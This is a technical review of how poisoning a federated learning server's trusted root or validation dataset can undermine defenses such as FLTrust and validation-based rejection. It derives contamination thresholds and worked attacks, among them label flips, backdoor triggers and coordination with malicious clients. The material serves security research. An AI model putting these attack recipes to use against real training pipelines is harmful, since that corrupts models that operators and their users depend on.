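# Poisoning of the server's trusted dataset in federated learning defenses

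## Why servers hold trusted data and who could tamper with them

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model, which the server combines with those from other clients. Google has used this method to improve next-word prediction in Gboard, its smartphone keyboard, without collecting everything people type.

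Because the server never receives the data a client used to compute its model update, the operator cannot check whether the client trained honestly. Some defenses therefore give the server a small dataset that the operator assumes is clean and uses to judge the clients. If an attacker corrupts that dataset, the defense may reject honest clients and favor malicious ones.

### One round, and one malicious client

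Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to all clients or a sample of them. Each of them trains its copy on its own examples and sends back an update, which is the new parameters minus the old ones. The server combines the updates into one, adds it to the model, and begins the next round. In the Gboard system described in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), the server needed 100 to 500 client updates to close a round. Training ran for 3,000 rounds over four to five days and drew on 1.5 million clients.

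The standard way to combine updates is to average them, weighting each client by its number of training examples. This works well if every client is honest, but a single malicious client can set the average to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds up the clients' updates with fixed weights. In the proof, the attacker chooses the total it wants, subtracts what the other clients are sending, and submits the remainder. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, nine honest ones propose to raise a parameter by 1, and the attacker wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends −59, which brings the total to −50 and the average to −5. The attacker can do this for every parameter at once.

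The proof assumes that the attacker sees the other updates first. Real attackers usually don't, but they can get much of the same effect by multiplying their own updates until they outweigh the rest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *FLTrust* with 100 clients learning to read handwritten digits. Twenty malicious clients scaled up their updates a hundredfold. When an image carried a small planted pattern, the finished model nearly always read it as the digit the attacker had chosen. The model misread only 2% of ordinary images, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

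### From comparing clients to a dataset of the server's own

Early defenses compare clients' updates with one another and discount the outliers. One rule takes the median of the proposed values for each parameter, while the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, picks the single update closest to its nearest neighbors.

All of these rules infer which updates are honest from what most clients send, and this inference fails once malicious clients are numerous. If 51 of 100 clients send the same false value for a parameter, the median is that false value. Krum's guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 defenses and lists the bound that each one assumes. Sixteen require malicious clients to be a minority,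 and one of these, Bulyan, requires them to be fewer than a quarter. The assumption is still standard, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense against backdoors, also makes it. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) explains that manipulation would be trivial if more than half of the clients were malicious. But an operator who lets anyone join has no good way to enforce such a limit, since an attacker can register as many fake clients as the sign-up process allows.

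A minority of malicious clients can also be enough to defeat these methods. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) introduced attacks tailored to the combining rule, in which malicious clients push the model the wrong way while keeping their updates close enough to the honest ones to pass the comparison. When Cao and colleagues ran the version built for Krum with 20% malicious clients, the digit reader's error rate under Krum rose from 10% to 91%. They argued that these methods fail because they have no "root of trust". Since any client could be malicious, the server has no trusted reference for judging the updates it receives.

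Some defenses rely on a trusted dataset, meaning any data that the server holds and the operator assumes to be clean. They use this data in two ways. With a root dataset, the server trains on its own examples in every round, as a client would, to obtain a reference update, g0. In FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, the server then gives each client a trust score, a weight that grows with the agreement between the client's update and g0. With a validation dataset, the server applies a client's update to the model, measures the loss or accuracy on its examples, and uses the result to decide which updates to keep.

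A small root dataset can protect training well if it is clean. With about 100 examples, FLTrust withstood attacks designed specifically against it while 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, and its models were as accurate as those from plain averaging without any attack. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 92% accuracy on handwritten digits across a set of attacks on client updates, against 83% for the runner-up. Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the final model can be from the best one, which holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the root examples are drawn independently from the true data, so the guarantee no longer applies once the root dataset is poisoned.

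An attacker can try to place a few examples where the operator will collect them, instead of recruiting a large share of the clients. The contamination rate, ε, is the share of the trusted dataset that the attacker controls. In a dataset of 100 examples, altering only ten gives ε = 0.10.

### What a poisoned example looks like

Label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, gives an example a wrong label without changing its content, so that an image of a 2 enters the dataset as a 7. Anyone who looks at the image can see the mistake, but it is less obvious in the updates that come from training on such data. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which extends FLTrust by scoring clients within smaller groups, brought no gain against label flipping on two of its image datasets. According to the paper, this is because updates trained on wrong labels remain mathematically plausible and agree with one another.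 That result concerns poisoned clients and a clean root dataset, but it suggests that mislabeled root data would also be hard to detect from the updates alone.

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that a trigger activates. For example, the attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with the sticker.

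In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters an example whose label still looks correct, so the attacker doesn't need access to the labeling process. For example, an attacker might upload a photograph of a dog with faint changes to its pixels and wait for the defender to collect it and label it "dog". The changes then steer the trained model toward an error that the attacker wants. A backdoor can also be clean-label if the trigger looks innocent and the attacker adds it only to examples that already belong to the target class.

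### Where trusted data come from

The operator's own staff are the most closely held source of trusted data. Employees can write text, take photographs or label existing examples, and only they, their supervisors and whoever administers the storage can change the result. Cao and colleagues write that Google has its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. A company may also keep some of the data it first used to build the model. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider retains 1,000 images from its own first stage of training, which costs almost nothing. Staff control this retained data now, but anyone who could contribute to the original collection could have put poisoned examples in it.

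Other sources of server data are open to outsiders. Some operators ask users to opt in to sharing data, as the Gboard study did for its server-side training, and anyone who can install the app can then contribute. Contributors, curators and whoever controls the hosting site can all add material to a public dataset. If the operator's software collects web content, the owner of any page it visits can supply data. Google Research's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* describes a model that was trained on examples from annotated web pages before training moved to phones. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that outsiders can tamper with this kind of data at low cost. Neither Google project used its server-side data to judge clients, but both are examples of where a server's data come from in practice, and a defense that needs trusted data could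 draw on the same sources.

Letting only staff contribute to the server's dataset keeps attackers out, but it also keeps out much of the variety that the dataset needs to resemble the clients' data. The resemblance is often poor even when the operator collects data from a broad group of people. The Gboard researchers considered their opt-in logs less representative than the text stored on phones, partly because the logs covered typing only in Google's own apps. On the phones' data, the model trained from logs guessed the next word correctly 15.0% of the time, and the federated model did so 15.8% of the time. A few dozen employees typing in an office are presumably even less representative of users.

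### A weakness that the designers acknowledged

Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust "may not be robust against poisoned root dataset". They say the poison could come from data the operator collects from the internet, or an insider could plant it. They propose that the service provider have employees generate and label the examples, and they expect the cost to be small because FLTrust needs only about 100 of them.

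Having employees make the root dataset is sensible advice, but it only protects against poisoned data from the internet. It doesn't protect against insiders, because the employees are the insiders. It also suits some tasks far better than others. Anyone can write digits by hand, but one of the paper's own test sets consists of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, which office staff cannot produce on request. The experiments also did not use data made by employees. Cao and colleagues drew their root examples from the same pool as the clients' clean training data, and excluded attacks on the server from their threat model. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well a root dataset made by staff would work, and no evidence about a poisoned one.

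The general warning is older than FLTrust. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied centralized learning, where all training data sit in one place and the defender tries to filter out the poison. They reviewed filters that rely on a trusted subset, including one that trains a model on the trusted data alone, trains another with a single new example added, and rejects the example if the two models differ too much. They observed that such defenses are particularly vulnerable to attackers who compromise the trusted data, for example through clean-label attacks that people fail to notice. Such attacks can also defeat the employee remedy unless staff create every example themselves, because staff who label photographs found elsewhere will give a clean-label poison its correct label and accept it.

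Koh and colleagues made this point in a survey of related work but did not test it. *De-Pois* (2021), which presents a later centralized defense, reports a test. Mixing poison into the trusted data lowered accuracy and a related score by about 10% on average over three datasets, and performance dropped quickly once more than 20% of the trusted data was poisoned. De-Pois uses its trusted data quite differently from FLTrust, so these figures cannot be applied to federated learning, but they confirm that at least one defense of this family has the weakness.

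### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker who controls only part of the trusted dataset can make the server misjudge honest clients, but has no malicious update of their own for the server to favor. An attacker who also controls clients is much stronger, because those clients can send updates that the corrupted dataset leads the server to favor. The field's usual terms do not quite fit the weaker attacker. The study of federated ranking counts the server and the clients as insiders, and eavesdroppers and users of the finished model as outsiders. Someone who edits a web page that the server later collects has no role in the system but still changes the server's data.

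Attackers also differ in what they know. Many backdoor attacks require no knowledge of the model, and some do not even require knowledge of the training data. Attacks that try to ruin overall accuracy with very little poison need more knowledge, and those of Koh and colleagues used knowledge of both. Most of their attacks still worked when the defender's training method differed from what the attacker had assumed, except against a filter that discards examples the model fits badly. They argue that defenders should plan for a well-informed attacker. Cao and colleagues did so on the client side, where their strongest attacker could see every client's update and could read but not alter the reference update g0. With 20% malicious clients, the error rate on handwritten digits stayed at 4% to 6%.

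### Poison, noise and honest bias

Annotators also mislabel examples by accident, but their mistakes tend to scatter, with one 2 labeled as a 7 and another as a 3. Such errors should partly cancel out in the reference update g0, while an attacker who relabels every 2 as a 7 pushes it consistently in one direction. This is derived rather than measured, and annotators' mistakes can be lopsided too, since people confuse some classes more than others. According to Koh and colleagues, anomaly detectors are good at finding errors that arise independently, but an attacker can place poisoned examples close together so that each makes the others look normal. With 3% poison arranged to evade such filters, they raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%.

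A trusted dataset can also be a poor sample even if all its data is correct. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the 100 root examples drawn from a single class. On handwritten digits divided unevenly among the clients, FLTrust's error rates under attack were at most 8% when that share was 40% or less. At 80%, the error rate was 11% without an attack but 90% under the attack designed against FLTrust. *XFED* (2026) also reports, for a dataset of shopping records, that accuracy fell and malicious clients did more damage as the root dataset became more biased.

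These experiments involved no poisoning, but an attacker could create the same imbalance by supplying many genuine, correctly labeled examples of one class. Checking the examples one at a time would miss the problem, but counting the examples in each class would reveal it.

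## How corrupted root data change trust scores

A defense with a root dataset compares every client's update with the same reference update, g0, computed from that dataset. An attacker who alters the root data can therefore change the weight of every client, including clients the attacker has no access to. FLTrust is the standard example of such a defense.

### How FLTrust turns root data into weights

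The server computes g0 by taking the same number of training steps as a client, at the same learning rate. Like any update, g0 is a list of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's direction shows which parameters to raise or lower and in what proportion, and its length shows the overall size of the change.

The server then computes the cosine similarity between g0 and each client's update gᵢ:

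cᵢ = (gᵢ · g0) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g0‖)

The dot product gᵢ · g0 multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of an update. The similarity is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. The trust score is this similarity with negative values replaced by zero:

TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

Next, the server stretches or shrinks every client update to the length of g0. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights, and adds the result to the model after multiplying it by a learning rate:

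g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g0‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose a model has two parameters and g0 is (1, 0). One client sends (5, 0), which gets a score of 1 and shrinks to (1, 0). Another sends (3, 4), which gets a score of 0.6 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). An attacker sends (−100, 0), which gets a score of 0 and so has no effect on the weighted average of (0.85, 0.30).

Both the clipping at zero and the rescaling are essential. Cao and colleagues tested the defense on handwritten digits with 20% malicious clients, removing each step in turn. Without the clipping, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% with no attack, and to 90% or more under every attack. Without the rescaling, malicious clients that scaled up their updates raised the error rate to 94%.

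The reference update thus determines which clients influence the model and how far it can move, since an average of vectors of length ‖g0‖ cannot be longer than ‖g0‖. Every update with a positive score points at least partly in the direction of g0, so their weighted average does too. This prevents malicious clients from reversing the model's direction when g0 is correct, but it also prevents honest clients from doing so when g0 points the wrong way.

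In practice, trust scores are less clear-cut than 1 and 0. *Federated Art Chase* reports them for ten clients learning to recognize sketches, with a clean root dataset of 1,000 images. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients 0.16 to 0.29, and no client scored zero. When three of the ten clients tried to plant a backdoor, FLTrust reduced their combined weight to 18%, from 34% under plain averaging, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 22% to 2%. The average gap between honest and malicious scores was only 0.14 to 0.27, so an attacker would not have to turn g0 very far to close it.

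### The point at which the reference update reverses

In the simplest case, every clean root example pulls the model in one direction with strength 1, and every poisoned example pulls the opposite way with strength k. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, the average pull is

g0 = (1 − ε) − kε = 1 − ε(1 + k)

This turns negative when ε exceeds 1/(1 + k). If poisoned examples pull as hard as clean ones (k = 1), the attacker must poison more than half of the dataset. If they pull nine times as hard (k = 9), the attacker must poison just over 10%, or 11 examples out of 100.

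With k = 9 and 5% poison, g0 is 0.5. Honest clients still score 1 because g0 points in the right direction, but the model moves only half as far in each round. At 10%, g0 is 0 and the cosine similarity is undefined. At 20%, g0 is −1, the same length as the clean reference update but in the opposite direction. Honest clients then score 0, and a malicious client that sends the reverse of an honest update scores 1.

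In this idealized case, an operator who watches only the trust scores gets no warning before they flip. The shrinking length of g0 is an earlier sign, but an ambiguous one, because g0 also shrinks when the model has little left to learn. The scores should change more gradually in a real model. A reference update computed from 100 examples contains random error in many directions, and the poison cancels the useful part of the update but not this error. As the useful part shrinks, the error makes up more of what is left, so honest clients' scores should drift toward zero before g0 reverses.

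Sampling makes the threshold even less sharp. In most of the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the server computed g0 from a random batch of 32 of its 100 root examples. With k = 9, g0 reverses whenever a batch contains four or more poisoned examples. This happens in about 40% of rounds if ten of the 100 root examples are poisoned, and in about 3.5% of rounds if five are, which is half the threshold.

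### Why poison gains strength as the model learns

Training corrects a model's errors, so an example that the model already handles well changes it very little. If that example is mislabeled, the model's correct prediction counts as a large error and produces a large correction.

*Federated Art Chase* gives the formula for a classifier's output layer, which can be used to calculate k. Let p be the probability the model gives an image's true class. If the label is correct, training raises the output for that class with strength 1 − p. If the label is wrong, training lowers that output with strength p. The ratio of the second strength to the first is k = p/(1 − p), so the threshold 1/(1 + k) equals 1 − p.

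| Probability the model gives the true class | Relative strength of a wrong label (k) | Contamination rate at which g0 reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

These values are for a single output, under the assumption that all images have the same features. In real images, features vary in strength, and training multiplies each correction by that strength, so an attacker could raise k further by choosing images with unusually strong features.

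Many federated systems start from a model that is already accurate, so k is high from the first round. The model in *Federated Art Chase* had an average test loss of 0.097 before federated training. The loss on an image is −ln p, which is never smaller than 1 − p. On such images, correct labels would therefore pull with an average strength of at most 0.097, and wrong labels with at least 0.903. By this rough estimate, slightly fewer than 100 mislabeled images among the server's 1,000 would reverse the pull on the true class. The study's training method rescales the step for each parameter, so the real number could be quite different.

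If the wrong labels are spread evenly over all classes, a reversed g0 would mostly limit the model's confidence rather than ruin the model. The reversed g0 makes the model less confident, which lowers k until g0 points forward again. The balance is at p = 1 − ε, so with 10% wrong labels, the model would end up about 90% confident in the right answer and would still choose it.

An attacker can avoid this limit by relabeling images from a single class. Suppose the root dataset has ten images of each digit and the attacker relabels six of the 2s as 7s, so ε is only 6%. Suppose also that the model gives the true label of every digit a probability of 0.95, that training on one digit does not affect the others, and that each client also has ten images per digit. For each of the nine untouched digits, the ten root images push the model toward the true label with a combined strength of 0.5. For the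 2s, the four correctly labeled images push toward the true label with a combined strength of 0.2 and the six mislabeled ones push away from it with 5.7, for a net of −5.5. An honest client's images push toward the true label with a strength of 0.5 for each of the ten digits. The cosine similarity between its update and g0 is about −0.06, so its trust score is zero. A malicious client that relabels all its 2s as 7s gets a score of 0.99.

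In this example, honest clients' trust scores would stay at zero until the model's probability for the true label of a 2 fell to about 0.44, if the other digits remained at 0.95. By then the model would classify 2s as 7s. The assumptions are crude, since digits share most of a real network's parameters, but the example shows that the overall contamination rate can understate the danger, because the six mislabeled images are only 6% of the dataset but 60% of the 2s.

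### What happens when honest clients score zero

Once every honest client has a score of zero, a single malicious client with a positive score gets all the weight. This is true whether the attacker controls 1 or 60 of 100 clients. The rescaling still limits the client's update to the length of g0, but the poison can change that length. In the example of the relabeled 2s, the poisoned g0 is 3.6 times as long as a clean one, so the malicious client would move the model faster than honest clients normally could.

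*FoggyTrust* describes a similar failure with clean root data. It attributes its weak results against label flipping to rounds in which malicious updates receive more weight than honest ones. It scores clients in groups of ten instead of 100, so it tolerates fewer such errors. An attacker who poisoned g0 would produce this ordering deliberately, and in a small group a malicious client could easily be the only one with a positive score.

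If the attacker has no clients, every score may be zero. The original FLTrust formula then divides zero by zero, and Cao and colleagues do not say what the server should do. The version in *Federated Art Chase* applies g0 itself to the model. This is reasonable if g0 is clean, since the server's own update is then the only one it has reason to trust. All scores were positive in the study's experiments, so this rule was never used. But a reversed g0 would itself cause honest clients to score zero, and the server would then apply the poisoned update directly, even without a malicious client. Leaving the model unchanged for that round and alerting the operator would be safer, although an attacker could then stall training.

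Some defenses add the server's update to the average in every round, which lets a poisoned root dataset directly alter the model. Cao and colleagues found that doing this made FLTrust much weaker even with clean root data. Under an attack designed for the defense, the error rate on handwritten digits was 94%, compared with 6% for the standard version. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) reports the opposite effect for RepGuard, a defense for systems that detect network intrusions. RepGuard compares how models represent data internally and mixes the server's update into the average. Without the mixing, a backdoor's success rate rose from 49% to 71%, though results varied widely between runs.

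### A backdoor planted in the root dataset

An attacker who wants a backdoor wants the model to learn the response to the trigger while still learning its normal task, so the attacker has no reason to reverse g0. The two goals can be represented as perpendicular directions, where clean examples move the model along (1, 0) and examples with the trigger move it along (0, 1).

Suppose 10% of the root dataset carries the trigger and the attacker's label, and these examples pull five times as hard as clean ones. Then

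g0 = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 5) = (0.9, 0.5)

The length of g0 is about 1.03. Honest clients send (1, 0), and their score drops from 1 to 0.9/1.03, or about 0.87. Malicious clients send (0, 1), and their score rises from 0 to 0.5/1.03, or about 0.49. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, the honest scores add up to about 69.9 and the malicious scores to 9.7, so the malicious clients get about 12% of the weight. Plain averaging of equally long updates would have given them 20%, so the defense still reduces their influence but no longer eliminates it.

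The tilt grows with k. If examples with the trigger pull 20 times as hard as clean ones, honest clients score 0.41 and malicious clients 0.91, and the 20 attackers get about 36% of the weight. The ratio can get this high late in training, when clean examples pull weakly, if the model has not yet learned the backdoor. Once it has, the examples with the trigger also pull weakly and the scores return to normal. If honest training then started to erase the backdoor, these examples would pull harder again and restore some of the attackers' weight.

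The starting score of zero exaggerates the poison's effect. Real malicious clients train on a mixture of normal and triggered data, so they get some weight even when the root dataset is clean. In *Federated Art Chase*, 80% of each backdoor client's data was ordinary, and these clients' trust scores averaged 0.16 to 0.25. In the two-direction example, attackers who choose the best mixture can move the model in the backdoor direction by about 0.11 per round when g0 is clean and about 0.18 when g0 is poisoned to (0.9, 0.5). The poison increases their effect by roughly two thirds, while attackers who send only the backdoor direction go from no effect to 0.13.

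How much poisoning the root dataset helps an attacker also depends on how well the defense works with clean root data. In the original experiments, backdoors succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time. FLTrust did far worse in Tusar and Sazid's experiments, which used network traffic data, ten clients (two of them malicious) and at least 1,024 clean root examples. On one dataset, a strong trigger succeeded 93% of the time against FLTrust and 95% with no defense, while a weak trigger succeeded 23% of the time against FLTrust and 40% with no defense. On another dataset, FLTrust reduced the success of a strong trigger from nearly 100% to 59%. When a backdoor already succeeds 93% of the time, an attacker has little reason to poison the root dataset, and a researcher could hardly measure the effect.

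### Coordinating the poison with malicious clients

In standard FLTrust, a backdoor in the root dataset cannot reach the global model by itself, because the server uses g0 to weight and rescale the clients' updates but does not add it to them. If all clients are honest, none of their updates contains the backdoor, and no choice of weights can create it. The attacker also needs at least one malicious client, unless the defense applies g0 directly to the global model.

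The poisoned examples and the malicious clients must also use the same trigger and target label. This is easy for an attacker who controls both, and it does not require reading anything on the server. A malicious client can train on a local copy of the poisoned examples mixed with ordinary data. Its update should then resemble the server's update, g0, because the server trains on a similar mixture in the same way.

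When the root data are clean, even full knowledge of g0 helps an attacker little. To get a high score, a malicious client has to send an update that resembles useful training, and such an update does little harm. This is the main reason FLTrust withstood the attack designed against it, in which the attacker knew g0 exactly. If the root dataset is poisoned, however, a harmful update can get a high score.

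Mislabeled root data also affect the scores more once the model has become confident. When training starts from scratch on a ten-class task, the model gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so k is only about 0.11 and a small amount of mislabeled data barely changes the scores. Malicious clients could behave honestly during this period and attack later. FLTrust recomputes every score in every round, so early honesty does not raise their later scores, but it does help the model reach the stage at which the poison has the most effect.

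### The proof assumes clean data

The theorem that Cao and colleagues give for FLTrust states that, with high probability, the distance between the model after t rounds, wᵗ, and the best possible model, w*, satisfies

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

The first term is meant to shrink as training continues, while the second is an error that remains. In the second term, α is the learning rate and Δ₁ reflects the random error of a small root dataset. Δ₁ falls with the square root of the number of root examples, so quadrupling the examples halves it.

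The proof starts from a lemma about a single round. Here ∇F is the true gradient, the direction that training on unlimited clean data would give, and g and g0 also stand for gradients:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g0 − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖

The lemma bounds the error of the combined update by the error of g0. It relies only on the clipping and rescaling, so it also holds when the root data are poisoned. The next step of the proof, which shows that g0 is close to ∇F, relies on the assumption that the root examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the clients' data.

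Poisoned examples break that assumption. If ∇P is the average gradient of the poisoned examples, g0 is on average (1 − ε)∇F + ε∇P. This average is a distance ε‖∇P − ∇F‖ from the true gradient, which for a fixed ε does not depend on the size of the dataset. In the one-direction case the distance is ε(1 + k), and g0 reverses once this distance exceeds the length of the clean gradient.

Collecting more data from the same source therefore does not help. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples cuts the random error to a tenth, but if 10% of the new data is also poisoned, the bias stays the same. Above the threshold, the larger dataset increases the harm because g0 points the wrong way more consistently. Adding clean data from another source helps because it lowers ε. For example, if 10 of 100 examples are poisoned, adding 900 clean ones lowers ε from 10% to 1%.

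The theorem also has a flaw that has nothing to do with poisoning. The first term shrinks only if 1 − ρ is below 1, and the paper defines this quantity as

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL

Here μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, with μ no larger than L, and Δ₂ is another sampling error. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L. The square root is below 1 by at most μ²/(4L²), which is less than μ/L, so the sum is always greater than 1. The bound grows with every round and does not limit the final error, even for clean data, so the evidence that FLTrust works comes from its experiments.

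### Measurements with skewed root data

The closest published measurements come from the experiments with root datasets that hold too many genuine examples of one class. Cao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the error rate was 18% both when the root dataset was balanced and when 40% of its examples came from one class. It rose to 21% when that share was 60%, and to 90%, which is no better than guessing, when it was 80%. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, the error rate rose sooner, reaching 27%, 68% and 90% at the same three shares.

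The amount of skew in the root data that the defense could tolerate varied with the task. When 80% of the root data came from one class, the error rate without an attack was only 7% for recognizing a phone user's activity and 13% for tissue images. But the designed attack raised the tissue error to 89% even when only 60% of the root data came from one class. Skew could also make the defense fail against an attack without disrupting ordinary training. On handwritten digits divided evenly among the clients, a root dataset with 80% of one class gave an error rate of 5% without an attack and 78% when malicious clients flipped labels. With a balanced root dataset, the error rate was 4% with or without label flipping.

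*XFED* measured a steadier decline on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. As the share of one class in the root dataset rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%. An attack by 20% of the clients lowered accuracy by a further 8.8 percentage points at the 10% share and 17.1 points at the 90% share, to about 65% and 43%.

These results show that FLTrust depends heavily on the direction of g0, but they come from skewed root data, not poisoned data. A skewed root dataset overrepresents a class with genuine examples, so honest clients who hold that class send updates that agree with g0. Poisoning can turn g0 against every honest client's update, or in a direction that no honest client shares. Consistent with this difference, skew barely affected backdoors in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Their success rate stayed at or below 6% in every case except the activity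 data with a root dataset drawn entirely from one class. This is expected from the derivation, since extra photographs of a class contain no trigger and do not tilt g0 toward one.

Skewing the class balance is also an inefficient attack. An attacker who adds only genuine examples of one class to a balanced ten-class dataset needs a contamination rate of about 56% to bring that class to 60% of the total. At a rate of 10%, the class would make up only 19%. In the experiments, a share of 20% raised error rates by no more than one percentage point. If the derivation is right, a 10% contamination rate could reverse g0 if the added examples had wrong labels. Operators therefore cannot use the skew experiments to determine how much poison is safe.

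### No direct test found

A search found no experiment that flips labels or plants triggers in a root dataset and then measures the effect on trust scores or the final model. The inverted scores and backdoor figures above are therefore derived rather than measured.

Later work has largely kept the assumption that the root dataset is clean. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023) compares a representative trusted dataset with one biased toward a single class, as the FLTrust experiments did. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also takes its reference direction from a root dataset. It suggests building the dataset from samples the server already has, an institution's own data, or samples that people have agreed to share and staff have verified, and adds that existing data-cleaning techniques could make it more reliable. The derivation applies in outline to any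 method that judges clients by a direction computed from root data, although the thresholds will depend on how the method uses that direction.

A direct test would take little computing time. The code for *Federated Art Chase* is public, and 50 rounds with FLTrust took about 12 seconds on a rented graphics processor. A researcher could relabel 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the 1,000 root images and record the length of g0 and every client's score in each round. The derivation predicts that honest scores will fall toward zero at a contamination rate of roughly 10%, and at a lower rate as the model becomes more confident. If scores stayed high well beyond that rate, it would mean that the differences between real images weaken the poison considerably. Running the test with and without malicious clients would show how much of the damage depends on coordination with them.

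## How corrupted validation data change which updates are accepted

Defenses with a validation dataset test each update on that data instead of comparing its direction with a reference, and they keep, drop or weight the update according to how well the updated model performs. They all assume that a malicious update must score as well as an honest one to be accepted, and that an update that scores that well should do little harm.

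In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) describe a defense that averages the client models that score best on the server's validation data. They argue that even if the top model comes from an attacker, it does better on this data than at least one honest model, provided the server's loss approximates the true loss reasonably well. An attacker who controls part of the validation data can break that condition, and a harmful update may then score well because of the harm it does.

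### Rejection by error rate and by loss

Fang and colleagues, who devised the attacks tailored to each combining rule, also proposed two defenses of this kind. For each client, the server computes the next global model twice, once with the client's update and once without it. Error-rate rejection measures how much the update raises the error rate on the validation dataset. Loss-based rejection measures how much it raises the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an example's recorded label. The server then removes the c updates that raise the error rate or loss the most, where c is the largest number of malicious clients the operator expects.

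In their tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the validation dataset held 100 handwritten digits. An attack on the trimmed mean raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Loss-based rejection brought it back to 12%, but error-rate rejection lowered it only to 21%. Neither defense was enough against the attack built for Krum. The error rate under that attack was 72% without the defenses, 62% with error-rate rejection and 58% with loss-based rejection.

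Error-rate rejection probably did worse because the error rate is a coarse measure. With 100 examples, it moves in steps of one percentage point, and adding one client out of 100 often changes no prediction. The loss also changes when the model's confidence shifts slightly.

A poisoned example has more influence when the server judges updates by loss rather than error rate. Under error-rate rejection, one example in 100 can shift a client's result by at most one percentage point, and only if the client's update changes the model's prediction for that example. The loss on a single example has no upper limit. If an honest model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that example is 6.9, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. One such example in 100 adds 0.069 to the honest model's average loss, and an update that trains the model to predict the attacker's label removes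 nearly all of that increase.

### How much poison it takes to change a ranking

Suppose the server measures the accuracy of two models and keeps the better one. The honest model is 90% accurate on clean examples and never gives the backdoor label. The backdoored model is 89% accurate on clean examples and always gives the attacker's label when it sees the trigger. If a fraction ε of the validation dataset carries the trigger and that label, the measured accuracies are

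honest model: 0.90(1 − ε)

backdoored model: 0.89(1 − ε) + ε

The backdoored model ranks higher once ε, the poisoned fraction of the validation data, passes about 1%. In a dataset of 100 examples, one poisoned example leaves the two models nearly tied, at 89.10% and 89.11%. With two, the backdoored model leads 89.2% to 88.2%.

More generally, if the honest model leads by d on clean examples and the malicious model leads by s on poisoned ones, the ranking changes at

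ε = d/(d + s)

An untargeted attack, which tries to ruin the model's overall accuracy, needs far more poisoned data. Suppose the malicious model is 10% accurate on clean examples and matches every flipped label, while the honest model matches none. Then d is 0.8 and s is 1, and the malicious model scores higher than the honest one only when ε exceeds about 44%.

Attacks on a single class fall in between. Suppose the dataset has ten images of each digit, and the malicious model matches the honest one except that it classifies every 2 as a 7. On clean data, it trails by nine points. Each 2 that the attacker relabels as a 7 narrows the gap by two points, so five relabeled images put the malicious model ahead.

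| Malicious model | Honest model's lead on clean data | Contamination rate that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a trigger, otherwise nearly normal | 1 point | about 1% |
| Reads every 2 as a 7 | 9 points | about 5% |
| Wrong on 90% of all inputs | 80 points | about 44% |

The amount of poison needed therefore depends mainly on how close the competing models' performance is on clean data. Attackers who plant backdoors try to keep ordinary accuracy high, so their models tend to perform about as well as the alternatives. Ranking by loss can reduce the amount needed further. If one model has an average loss of 0.30 on clean examples and 6.9 on poisoned ones, and the other has 0.31 and 0.01, the ranking changes when about 0.15% of the validation examples are poisoned, or one in 700.

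These thresholds are calculated, and real ones could be higher because the model may respond to the trigger only some of the time after one round of training, which lowers s. Published experiments with these defenses generally assume clean server data. *SLVR* (2025), in which clients supply the validation data, is unusual in that its threat model includes maliciously crafted validation data.

### Zeno and Zeno++

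Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, developed their defense for distributed training, where many machines send gradients to a server. A gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the server moves the model the opposite way. Zeno scores a gradient u as

Score = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

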